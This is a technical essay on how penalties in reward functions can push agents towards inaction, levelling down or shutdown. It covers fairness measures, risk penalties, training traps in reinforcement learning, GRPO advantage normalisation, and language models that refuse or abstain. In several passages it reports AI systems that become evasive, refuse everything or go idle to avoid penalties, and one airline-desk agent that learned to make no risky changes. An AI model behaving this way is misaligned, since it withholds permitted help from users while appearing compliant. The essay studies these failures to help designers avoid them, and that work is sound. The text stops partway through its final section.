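If one person gets twice as much as another, halving both shares halves the gap between them and cuts the variance to a quarter, even though the ratio stays the same. An agent can therefore reduce a penalty on either measure just by doing less. The Gini coefficient depends only on proportions, so an agent gains nothing by cutting everyone's share by the same percentage until the total reaches zero.

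Other measures of proportion have the same problem when nobody is served. The fairness penalty in the ventilator study by Li and colleagues compares the ethnic mix of ventilated patients with that of all patients who needed ventilation, so it is undefined if nobody has been ventilated. In their simulations, where the program always gave out the available ventilators, adding this penalty raised the allocation rate for Black patients from 72.5 to 80.0 per cent and lowered the rate for White patients from 84.5 to 82.8 per cent, without reducing survival. An equity penalty can thus work well when the system cannot withhold the service.

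Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, train systems that share resources among several agents, with one weight on the total benefit and another on fairness. In their main experiments, they measure fairness by variance. They point out that a state where nobody has anything is perfectly fair, and that any first allocation can incur a large fairness penalty.

One of their tasks has four agents and a single job that only one agent can do at a time, for 1 point per time step. After the first agent earns a point, the holdings are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance has risen from 0 to 0.1875. Once each agent has had one turn, the variance is back to 0 and the total benefit is 4. Sharing the job is clearly better than leaving it empty, but an agent that looks only one step ahead may never start. Kumar and Yeoh give each agent a small random holding at the start of an episode so that the system does not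 begin perfectly equal, and they say this helped training considerably.

Their results on this task also show how variance can flatter an idle system. For comparison, they adapted an older method called SOTO, and one version of it earned nothing at all. Its variance was therefore zero, the best of the six methods in the comparison. One of Kumar and Yeoh's own methods earned 88.63 points in total, with a variance of 13.38. To choose which versions of their methods to report, they used the score

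0.1 × total benefit − 0.9 × variance

On the reported averages, the paper's method scores −3.18 and doing nothing scores 0. With weights of 0.14 and 0.86, the paper's method would score 0.90 and rank above doing nothing.

Kumar and Yeoh trained the idle version of SOTO on the sum of the logarithms of the agents' earnings, not on variance, so the variance penalty did not cause its idleness. That sum becomes very negative as earnings approach zero, and SOTO had the worst result of all six methods on it. The fault must therefore lie in the training or in the adaptation of SOTO to a task with a central allocator, which it was not designed for. A designer who looked only at variance would still have picked it as the fairest system.

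### Levelling down

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, removing inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect, even if a disaster removes it by making the better-off as badly off as everyone else. Many people find this absurd because nobody has gained anything. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

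Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that the disaster makes things worse overall. This position resembles a weighted sum of total benefit and equality, and whether it favours levelling down depends on the weights. Suppose one person has 10 units and another has 4, and the score is the total minus g times the difference between them. The unequal outcome scores 14 − 6g. Throwing away 6 of the richer person's units leaves both with 4, which scores 8, so levelling down wins if g is above 1. Leaving both people with nothing scores 0, which beats the original outcome only if g is above 14/6, or about 2.3. Even then, 4 units each would score higher than nothing, unless providing the service at that level had a running cost of more than 8 points, in which case shutting it down would score highest.

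In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin defends egalitarianism against the levelling-down objection by rejecting its assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Justice may be a counterexample, since many people think it would be bad if the wicked ended up happier than the good, even if changing this would benefit nobody. Temkin may be right about value in general, but the designer still has a problem, because a reward function gives points for being "better in one respect" and an optimiser will act to gain those points even when nobody benefits.

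Parfit also describes an alternative, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple formula for this is to add up the square roots of what people have. Going from 0 to 1 unit then adds 1 point, while going from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16. The formula favours the poor, but taking something away from anyone lowers the score, because each square root rises with the amount and the formula has no term for the difference between people. If two people have 10 and 4 units, the score is about 5.16, and levelling down to 4 each reduces it to 4.

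Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the objection to software that makes predictions about people, for example in medicine or lending, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Fairness methods for such software usually try to close the gap between groups in some measure of performance, such as the share of ill patients the system correctly identifies. Mittelstadt and his colleagues argue that many of these methods do so by making the system worse for the better-served group, and sometimes for every group. In a cancer test, equal detection rates help no one if the system achieves them by missing more tumours in one group.

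Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but say that researchers rarely measure or report its harms, which they would need to do to justify it. They recommend minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum level of performance for every group. For example, if a test must have a detection rate of at least 90 per cent for each group, making it worse for the group that already does well does not help to meet that requirement.

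A delivery simulation suggests how large the losses can be. In *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2021) studied a delivery company that must accept or refuse each request as it arrives. They note that serving nobody would make all regions trivially equal. They tested two cities, each with two regions and about 500 requests a day. Region 1 is further from the depot in one city and has fewer customers in the other.

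The table compares three policies. The first was trained only to serve as many customers as possible. The "equal cap" policy accepts requests from a region only while that region's acceptance rate is below a limit shared by both regions. The third was trained on an equal mix of the overall service rate and the lowest regional rate. Each cell gives the customers served per day, followed by the percentages of requests accepted in regions 1 and 2.

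| Setting | Most customers | Equal cap | Lowest region counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant region, 3 vans | 232 (27, 66) | 122 (24, 25) | 220 (43, 45) |
| Distant region, 5 vans | 343 (61, 76) | 203 (40, 41) | 341 (66, 71) |
| Sparse region, 3 vans | 249 (5, 62) | 140 (28, 28) | 233 (46, 47) |
| Sparse region, 5 vans | 370 (59, 78) | 235 (47, 47) | 348 (66, 71) |

In three of the four settings, the equal cap left both regions worse off than the policy that ignored fairness. Only the sparse region with three vans gained from the cap. Part of the loss must arise because the capped policy follows a simple fixed rule and does not look ahead to later requests, so the figures don't isolate the effect of equality. But they do show that equality did not require such poor service, because the third policy had nearly equal rates in every setting and served far more customers.

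### Ruling out the empty allocation

Fair division, the branch of economics that studies how to share goods, has a similar problem. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share than their own, so giving everyone nothing is envy-free. Economists therefore usually add another requirement, such as giving out all the goods, but then an envy-free allocation may not exist. If two patients need the same ventilator, giving it to either leaves the other envious, so the only envy-free choice is to give it to neither.

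*Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (Simonetto and Notarnicola, 2022) includes an equity penalty in a model of aid. The penalty is the squared difference between a community's outcome, such as life expectancy, and the average of its neighbours' outcomes. In the general version of the model, the aid agency may spend any amount up to its budget, and outcomes settle at a level proportional to funding. If the agency spends nothing, every outcome eventually falls to zero and the equity penalty disappears.

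Their example with nine African countries adds two rules that prevent this. The agency must spend its whole budget, and no country may get less than it spent on health at the start. Over ten simulated years, life expectancy rose faster in countries that began behind, such as Uganda, and more slowly in those that were ahead, such as Kenya. They ask whether it is fair to hold back the better-performing countries. Even under these rules, the agency can still direct money to where it closes gaps rather than where it does the most good.

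Another option is to reward the lowest level of service directly. The third delivery policy maximised

(1 − α) × overall service rate + α × lowest regional service rate

with α = 0.5. Both rates are zero if the company serves nobody, and neither can be negative, so no value of α from 0 to 1 can make closing the company better than serving every region a little. In training, Chen and colleagues used a version that gives some points for every accepted customer and extra points for one in the region that is currently behind. A refusal gives nothing. This worked much better than training on the rates themselves, which shift in awkward ways as new requests come in. The protection depends on the absence of other penalties, though. If the designer subtracts fuel costs, there is a break-even weight again.

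### The service floor in CoRe-MARL

Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, combine a reward for the lowest level of service with a gap penalty and a floor on total service. They trained a controller for six disaster-relief centres, each of which decides every day how much of its stock to hand out locally, keep in reserve or send to other centres. The daily reward is

R = 2q_min − 3E − 4 × max(0, 0.60 − Q)

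where q_min is the share of demand met at the worst-served centre, E is the service gap between centres, and Q is the share of demand met across the whole network. The last term is the floor. It subtracts nothing as long as the network meets at least 60 per cent of total demand, and increases steadily below that level. Chowdhury and colleagues say that it stops the system from achieving equality by serving all centres "equally poorly".

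They did not train a controller without the floor, but their reported averages are enough to work out what the reward would have been. The table gives the controller's results on 20 simulated disasters not used in training, along with two hypothetical policies. One follows the trained controller but cuts every centre each day to the level of the worst-served one, and the other closes all six centres.

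| Policy | Total demand met | Worst centre | Gap | Reward with floor | Reward without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing between centres | 66.9% | 23.7% | 0.264 | −0.58 | −0.32 |
| Surplus shared equally | 69.8% | 34.2% | 0.213 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Trained controller | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.177 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Trained controller, levelled down | 35.6% | 35.6% | 0 | −0.26 or lower | 0.71 |
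| All centres closed | 0% | 0% | 0 | −2.40 | 0 |

Without the floor, closing every centre would score higher than letting them operate without sharing, even though operating would meet two-thirds of demand. Closure still wouldn't be the best policy, because the trained controller would score higher, at 0.18. Levelling down is the greater danger, because withholding supplies from every centre except the worst-served one would raise the reward from 0.18 to 0.71 while helping nobody. With the floor, the same cut lowers the reward from −0.01 to −0.26 or less, so the floor prevents levelling down to the worst centre in this case, at least in theory.

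Once total service is above 60 per cent, serving more people at a well-supplied centre only widens the gap between centres, which lowers the reward. This may be why the trained controller met less of the total demand than centres that did not share. In a simulation based on Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022, the controller raised service in Charlotte County, the most affected area, from 35 to 55 per cent of demand. Service in Lee County fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Across the six counties, total service was 68.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without sharing and 74.9 per cent when centres shared their surplus equally.

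That transfers service to people in greater need, and many relief agencies would accept that trade-off. But the equal-sharing rule improved both total service and the worst centre's service compared with no sharing. In the simulated disasters, the worst centre's service did not differ significantly between this rule and the trained controller, though the controller did significantly better in the hurricane case. A higher floor, or a small service term that still applies above 60 per cent, might have preserved more of the total service, but nobody has tested this.

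### Multiplying instead of adding

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues use multiplication instead. They trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy where the other agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The program's goal is

equality × productivity

Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, so it is 1 when all incomes are the same and 0 when one agent has everything. At zero output, productivity is zero, so the product of equality and productivity is also zero, however the code handles the Gini coefficient, which is undefined when there is no income. Neither factor can be negative, so an economy that produces nothing gets the lowest possible score. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over a well-known tax formula by the economist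 Emmanuel Saez.

The product is closer to a weighted sum than it looks. The Gini coefficient has total income in its denominator, so multiplying by total income cancels it. For N people, the result is

total income − (sum of the differences between all pairs of people) ÷ (N − 1)

with each pair counted once. This is a service term with a gap penalty. With two people it comes to total income minus the difference between them, which is twice the lower income. For incomes of 10 and 4, the product is 8, and it is still 8 if the richer person's income falls to 4.

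In general, this is a rank-weighted welfare function in which the highest income has no weight and lower incomes have progressively more. Levelling down can never raise the score, but cutting the highest income to the level of the next one doesn't lower it either, so the gap penalty is as large as it can be without rewarding the destruction of income. As with the delivery reward, subtracting a separate penalty for energy or risk would remove the guarantee against shutdown.

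### Risk penalties and the scale of activity

Some risk penalties apply only when something bad happens. If each accident subtracts 5 points, the expected penalty is 5 times the expected number of accidents, and the calculation is the same as for energy. Other risk penalties depend on how widely outcomes vary, and they can make doing nothing score higher than an activity that is worthwhile on average.

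Suppose one unit of some activity gains 1 point with probability 0.9 and loses 5 points with probability 0.1. The average result is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

The variance is 3.24 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 1.8. The worst 10 per cent of outcomes all lose 5 points, so the average loss across those outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 5.

Now let the agent choose a level of activity x, which multiplies both the gain and the loss. A trader who doubles a bet is a simple example. The average result becomes 0.4x. If λ is the weight on the risk penalty, the scores are:

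| Risk penalty | Score at activity level x | Best activity level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.4x − 1.8λx | 0 if λ is above 0.222 |
| Average loss in the worst 10% | 0.4x − 5λx | 0 if λ is above 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.4x − 3.24λx² | 0.062/λ, so never 0 |

Standard deviation and tail loss grow in proportion to the activity level x, as does the average gain. If a penalty on either one exceeds the gain at one level of activity, it does so at every level, and the best choice is to stop completely. Variance, however, grows with the square of x, so cutting activity to a tenth cuts the gain to a tenth but the penalty to a hundredth. A small enough amount of activity is therefore always worthwhile. With λ = 0.5, the best x is about 0.12. A variance penalty on unequal service behaves the same way when the system can scale everyone's share up or down.

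A variance penalty can still cause shutdown if the agent cannot scale down its activity. When the only options are one full unit or nothing, as for a surgeon who must either operate or not, the activity scores 0.4 − 3.24λ, which is negative if λ is above about 0.123.

The results change again if the agent adds more units that succeed or fail independently, like an insurer that takes on more customers. With n units, the average gain is 0.4n and the variance is 3.24n, so a variance penalty above 0.123 now stops the activity however many units there are. The standard deviation is 1.8 times the square root of n, which grows more slowly than the average gain. With 100 units, the average gain is 40 and the standard deviation is 18, so the activity is worthwhile for any λ up to 2.22, ten times the limit for a single unit. Even the worst tenth of outcomes then gains about 7 points on average, so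 there is no tail loss. A designer therefore needs to know whether losses tend to happen together before choosing a measure of risk.

One fix is to count the harm that inaction causes. Suppose each unit of activity left undone loses 0.3 points for certain, because the people who needed it go without. The advantage of full activity over none then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Shutdown now scores higher only if the weight on the standard deviation is above 0.39, or the weight on the tail loss is above 0.15. Both thresholds are nearly twice as high as before, but a large enough risk penalty still favours shutdown.

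A limit on risk is a stronger fix. If the designer asks for the highest average gain with a standard deviation of at most 0.9, the best level of activity is 0.5. Any limit above zero allows some activity here, whereas a penalty that is slightly too heavy stops all activity. But if the activity comes only in whole units, a limit below 1.8 rules it out. The designer must also be able to justify the limit, because the agent will take risk up to the limit whenever more activity raises the average gain.

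### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-averse reinforcement learning can produce inaction even when an active policy scores better on the risk measure being optimised. A common method, CVaR policy gradient, runs the current policy many times and updates it using only the worst outcomes. Because the method discards the best runs, it may never learn from a good strategy that it happened to try. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) identified this flaw in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and called it "blindness to success".

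Suppose an agent is idle in 95 of 100 practice runs and scores 0 each time. In the other five, it tries a careful method that reliably earns 1 point. The algorithm updates the policy using only the worst ten runs, which all score 0. Greenberg and colleagues prove that when the whole tail has the same return, the update is zero, so the policy does not change. They also analyse how likely this is to continue over many consecutive updates. If the agent always used the careful method, even its worst runs would score 1, so inaction is not the best policy here, but the agent can get stuck in it during training.

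One alternative, CeSoR, learns from all the runs at first and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also samples difficult situations more often, so that the agent gets enough practice with them. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) repeats the diagnosis of blindness to success in a review of risk-sensitive methods, and contrasts them with an approach that updates the policy only when the reward is above a chosen percentile.

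If the designer judged the single risky unit in the earlier example only by its worst tenth of outcomes, acting would score −5 and doing nothing would score 0. Doing nothing would then be the best policy, so better training, including with CeSoR, would still lead to inaction.

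## How training settles on inaction

Training can settle on inaction even when an active policy would score higher, because the agent judges an activity by the results it gets as a beginner. Suppose each attempt at a task incurs 1 point of penalties, a success earns 20 points, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 points per attempt. A beginner that succeeds once in a hundred averages 0.01 × 20 − 1 = −0.8, which is worse than doing nothing. A learning trap then develops in four steps:

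1. The agent makes some attempts, and nearly all of them bring penalties without a reward.
2. Its estimate of the value of an attempt falls below zero.
3. The training algorithm makes attempts less likely.
4. The agent gets less practice, and has fewer chances of a success that would correct the estimate.

In this example the break-even success rate is 5 per cent. An agent that starts above this rate learns to make more attempts, while one that starts below it has to reach the rate before it stops trying. A few lucky early successes can therefore make two training runs with the same reward end in opposite ways.

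Inaction is also hard to unlearn. Many algorithms use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly in whichever direction raises the expected return. If the agent makes an attempt with probability q, the size of the adjustment is typically proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is one half and about 0.01 when q is 1 per cent, so the adjustment is about 25 times smaller for an agent that has almost stopped trying. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar process in language models that are allowed to decline to answer, and finds that they can recover, but only after an exponentially long time.

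### A car that learns to park

In Nguyen's mountain car experiment, parking was the best policy under some of the weights. In a later version with a continuous throttle, training can settle on parking even though it isn't the best policy. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the reward. The agent chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1, loses 0.1a² points at each step, and earns 100 points for reaching a flag at the top of the hill. The episode ends at the flag or after 1,000 steps.

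A parked car scores 0. Full throttle for all 1,000 steps would use up the 100 points earned for reaching the flag, so any car that gets there sooner has a positive total. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Colas and his co-authors used, a car at full throttle must reach the flag within about 240 steps to outscore a parked one, which a competent driver does comfortably.

Until the agent first reaches the flag, though, it receives only penalties, and the gentlest driving scores best. Colas and colleagues call this reward signal "deceptive". *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (2021) describes doing nothing in this task as locally optimal, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a large change would raise it substantially.

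Colas and his co-authors trained agents with DDPG, a popular algorithm at the time. One neural network, the critic, estimates the future reward of each action, and another, the actor, chooses the actions. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates, and random noise makes the agent explore. With noise added to the actions, the car reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of 1,000 trials. With noise added to the actor's internal parameters instead, it did so in 42 per cent of trials.

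For comparison, they ran a search that ignored the reward. It tried a few random policies, then varied them to produce as many different outcomes as possible, such as new positions for the car. This search found the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, often while it was still trying random policies. They conclude that the problem is easy for an algorithm that the reward does not mislead.

The comparison is imperfect because the search also explores differently. A random policy pushes the car the same way whenever it is at a given position and speed, which can build momentum, whereas noise on individual actions partly cancels out. The gap between 22 and 42 per cent suggests that this difference also matters.

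Colas and his co-authors then trained DDPG on recordings from the search, including successful runs. On this task it did slightly better than DDPG on its own, but worse than the search alone. So an agent may fail to learn from successful runs even when its training data contain many of them.

### When success comes too late

*The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes one way this can happen in a very simple task. The agent starts at the left end of a line and can move up to 0.1 units left or right at each step. Any move left from the starting point earns the reward and ends the episode, and there are no penalties.

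Even with one action in ten chosen at random, about 1 per cent of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run the actor had learned to move right at full speed, although the agent kept finding the reward through random actions. Runs that found the reward early were more likely to succeed. In 63 per cent of runs the agent found it within the first 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. Among runs that had not found it in the first 1,600 steps, 87 per cent succeeded.

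The cause is how DDPG updates its two networks, the actor and the critic. Before any reward arrives, the actor drifts to an extreme, in some runs full speed to the right. A slightly slower move to the right is also worth nothing, so the critic's estimates are flat around the actor's current choice. DDPG adjusts the actor only by the slope of those estimates at that choice, which is zero, so the actor doesn't change. The critic does assign a high value to a move left from the starting point, but its estimates for every later position are based on the actor continuing to move right, so the high value never spreads to other positions.

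Matheron and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the agent's behaviour with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps. All the new data then came from successful episodes, but the stuck runs did not recover. Two changes to the algorithm each quickly raised the success rate to 100 per cent. One was to compare 100 sampled actions and move the actor towards the best of them. The other was to use SAC, an algorithm whose actor chooses actions partly at random.

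They did not test mountain car, where the trap is probably worse because, until the agent succeeds, the energy penalty gives the critic a slope that points towards zero throttle. DDPG is an old algorithm, and the exact deadlock affects only DDPG and close relatives such as TD3. But early success matters for other algorithms too, because any agent that stops trying to reach the goal also stops collecting evidence about it.

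### Penalties that encourage exploration

Penalties can also make an agent explore more. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, trained an agent to walk along a chain of 60 positions to a goal at the far end. The agent learned faster when each step carried a one-point penalty than when the only reward was one point at the goal.

They trace this result to a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal brings a reward, the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step carries a penalty instead, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it has not, so it keeps trying new ones, and the time needed grows only with the square of the number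 of states.

Every action in the chain carries the penalty. In continuous mountain car the null action carries none, so its estimate stays at zero while the estimates for all other actions fall. A designer could penalize time as well as energy, which would lower the estimate for the null action too. This might not be enough for every algorithm, because a motionless car would still lose the fewest points among runs that never reach the flag.

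Sowerby and colleagues also rely on a chain that has no exit except the goal.

### Quitting early

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and 20 points for quitting, and the task takes at least 30 steps to finish. Quitting at once scores −20 and finishing scores at most −30, so the best policy is to quit immediately. More exploration will not help, because quitting is the true optimum, though a degenerate one. A reward of more than 10 points for finishing would make finishing in 30 steps better than quitting.

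Now suppose the shortest route takes only 15 steps. Finishing scores −15, which beats quitting. But an agent early in training that wanders for 60 steps before finishing scores −60, so it may learn to quit before it discovers the short route.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. In the 30-step task with a discount factor of 0.95, the later steps count for so little that finishing loses only about 15.7 points, which makes it better than quitting. With a factor of 0.99, finishing loses about 26 points, and quitting is better.

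A designer might add a constant to the reward at every step to make it less discouraging. If all episodes have the same length, this raises every policy's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent can influence the length, the constant favours longer episodes. The table shows the effect on the 30-step task without discounting, assuming the episode stops after 1,000 steps if the agent neither finishes nor quits.

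| Added to every step | Quit at once | Finish in 30 steps | Wander for 1,000 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −30 | −1,000 | Quit |
| 0.5 | −20 | −15 | −500 | Finish |
| 2 | −20 | 30 | 1,000 | Wander |

Finishing is the best policy only if the constant is between 1/3 and 1. The agent leaves too soon if the constant is lower, and has a reason never to finish if it is higher.

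There is a safer way to add rewards. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress towards the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain why this leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that never end. When we add up the extra rewards over time, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

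If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) is also left over. The agent can affect this term by choosing when and where to stop. If the potential in the 30-step task is the number of useful steps completed so far, and there is no discounting, finishing earns an extra 30 points. This raises the score for finishing from −30 to 0, while quitting at once earns nothing extra. The shaping changes the best policy from quitting to finishing.

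That is what the designer wants here, but with a different potential the leftover term could just as easily reward a useless ending. Forbes and colleagues describe Grzes's 2017 fix, which sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The agent then loses the 30 points on its last step, so quitting is again the best policy. This kind of shaping can guide an agent out of a learning trap, but it cannot repair a degenerate optimum, because it preserves the original ranking of policies.

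The success of reward shaping depends on its design. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) reports that agents in continuous mountain car ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. With ordinary potential-based shaping, they reached the goal in 20 per cent of trials. Two variants whose potentials also depend on the agent's actions raised this to 40 and 100 per cent.

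### Scoring attempts against each other

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning algorithms that have no critic, the best known of which is GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

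Suppose the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding a penalty changes this by giving the failed attempts different scores, but those differences come only from the penalty.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, show that the penalty's weight stops working in such a group. They wanted to shorten the long answers of reasoning models, so their penalty was for length, but the mathematics is the same for any penalty. Let o_i be the outcome of attempt i, p_i its penalty and α the weight on the penalty. The combined score is

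r_i = o_i − αp_i

Write ō and p̄ for the group averages, and σ_r and σ_p for the standard deviations of the scores and the penalties. The advantage is

A_i = [(o_i − ō) − α(p_i − p̄)] / σ_r

If every attempt fails, o_i − ō is zero for all of them, and the scores vary only because of the penalties, so σ_r = ασ_p. The weight α now appears on the top and the bottom and cancels:

A_i = −α(p_i − p̄) / (ασ_p) = −(p_i − p̄) / σ_p

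If four failed attempts have penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The weight α cancels out, so the advantages are the same whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. (In practice, programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so the cancellation fails for extremely small weights.) A designer who chose a small weight to limit the penalty's influence would still get its full effect on tasks that the model cannot yet do. If the model gave up immediately in the attempt with no penalty, training makes giving up more likely.

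The same cancellation occurs when every attempt succeeds, but there it does less harm, since the update can only favour one successful attempt over another. Between these extremes, Chen and colleagues treat outcome and penalty as roughly independent and derive an approximate strength for the penalty:

α / √(σ_o² + α²σ_p²)

Here σ_o² is the variance of the outcomes, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. Multiplying the penalty's strength by σ_p puts it on a common scale. With α = 0.1 and the penalties above, the result is about 0.35 when half the attempts succeed and 1 when they all fail. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the first figure to about 0.04 but leaves the second at 1. The penalty is therefore strongest when every attempt fails, which is when the model most needs to keep trying.

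Their remedy is to normalise the two signals separately, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation for each one, and only then to apply the weight:

A_i = (o_i − ō)/σ_o − α(p_i − p̄)/σ_p

When all attempts fail, the code sets the first part to zero, and the second part is proportional to α, as the designer intended. The table compares the two methods for the same four attempts, with α = 0.1. In the last two columns, the attempt with the largest penalty succeeds.

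| Penalty | All fail, combined | All fail, separate | Last succeeds, combined | Last succeeds, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 0.11 | −0.19 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −1.60 | −0.16 | 1.67 | 1.57 |

One success is enough to make both methods favour the successful attempt. Without a success, separate normalisation cuts the push towards inaction to a tenth but does not reverse it, so a model that fails every attempt for long enough could still drift into inaction. To stop the drift completely, the weight has to be zero on tasks where every attempt fails. Chen and his co-authors also propose a weight that falls to zero as the success rate does.

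With separate normalisation, changing the weight had a clear effect in the experiments on a small mathematical model. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 in one version of the method cut the average answer from 5,988 to 2,194 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lowered accuracy from 48.0 to 39.2 per cent. A designer can at least see this trade-off and choose a weight accordingly.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes the same separation for any number of rewards, and reports better learning of both correctness and format in a task where a model calls software tools. It adds a second normalisation across the whole batch of tasks, so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. If a designer weights the penalty before this second normalisation and every attempt in the batch fails, the weight cancels by the same arithmetic. This is unlikely in a large batch of mixed difficulty, but could happen early in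 training on hard tasks.

### What Li and Shi learned about penalties

The theorem-proving results of Li and Shi fit this account. They used a group-relative algorithm to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. The rule that only deducted points for rejected steps meant that rewards within any group could differ only in the penalties, as they do when every attempt fails. This helps explain why all three runs under that rule collapsed.

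The same collapse occurred on a simulated airline's customer-service desk. The penalties enforced generic good habits, such as confirming before making a change, that had worked well on other tasks. These habits did little to help here, because the difficulty was working out what the customer wanted and what the airline's policy allowed. The model learned to follow the rules perfectly by making no risky changes, and it became inactive within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not cause the collapse, but training with them did no better on average than training on the outcome alone.

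From these and other tests, Li and Shi derive four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
4. Make sure that the model tries the correct alternative early in training, and that it cannot earn the credit by trickery.

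The first rule is too broad as stated. A penalty for unmet demand, like the one in the dam examples, also punishes a lack of progress, yet it discourages inaction. A better version would depend on whether the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Their command-line test, on the TerminalBench benchmark, supports the second rule, since the penalty for harmful commands did not make the model passive while the outcome reward was in place. Yet the model completed only about one task in ten, so many groups must have contained only failures, and the outcome reward had no effect in those groups. The penalty also did not apply to harmless work, which probably mattered as much as the outcome reward.

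In a test on software repair, credits kept an 8-billion-parameter model active even though it fixed essentially no bugs. When trained on outcomes alone, the model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per attempt. With penalties for careless behaviour and credits for running tests and making edits, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of this increase is automatic, because the credits directly rewarded those actions, and the model still fixed no bugs.

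The fourth rule comes from a task with a hidden requirement. To change a protected file, the model first had to read an access file and request access. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but did nothing. The model never read the access file on its own, even when instructed to, so it never earned the reward for doing so. All the methods that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration to the training, the model solved every test case.

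They also tried replacing the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of its behaviour. In a small customer-service test, about 6 per cent of the violations the model flagged were false alarms, and training on the resulting penalties produced no successful tasks. A fixed rule averaged 33 per cent success over three runs, but the reported spread exactly matches one complete success and two complete failures. A checkable rule therefore looks better than a learned judge, but still unreliable.

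Most of these comparisons rest on two to five runs, and the paper gives both three and five as the number of runs behind one of its main results. Li and Shi wrote most of the penalty rules by hand and did not test the method on a live system. On TerminalBench, the success rate was 9.7 per cent with the penalty and 12.2 per cent without it, a difference well within the noise. Because success was so rare, the test cannot show whether a more capable model would give up useful work to avoid the penalty.

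## Refusal and abstention in language models

For a language model that answers questions, the do-nothing policy is to refuse every request or always say "I don't know." A model that does this never gives a harmful or false answer, so it avoids any penalty for harm or error, just as a parked car avoids penalties for acceleration.

### Harmlessness and evasive answers

If a developer scores responses only on harmlessness, the reward consists entirely of penalties. A model that refuses everything then gets the best possible score, unless one of the penalties is for the harm of leaving someone without help.

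Developers therefore reward helpfulness as well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used human preferences to train models to be both helpful and harmless. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), says the resulting models were "often evasive" on sensitive subjects and gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". It also calls such replies completely harmless, which explains why training for harmlessness could favour them.

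The follow-up, *Constitutional AI*, changed how raters compared responses. When two were similarly harmless, raters had to choose the more nuanced and transparent one, which put bare refusals at a disadvantage. Under this rule, the harmlessness scores of the older type of model fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The new models, which learned harmlessness from AI feedback, were almost never evasive.

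### When an answer is worth the risk

Penalties for false answers create a similar choice. Suppose a model scores +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which means saying "I don't know". If p is its chance of being right, answering scores on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is better than abstaining only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The table gives the average score for answering four questions with different chances of success.

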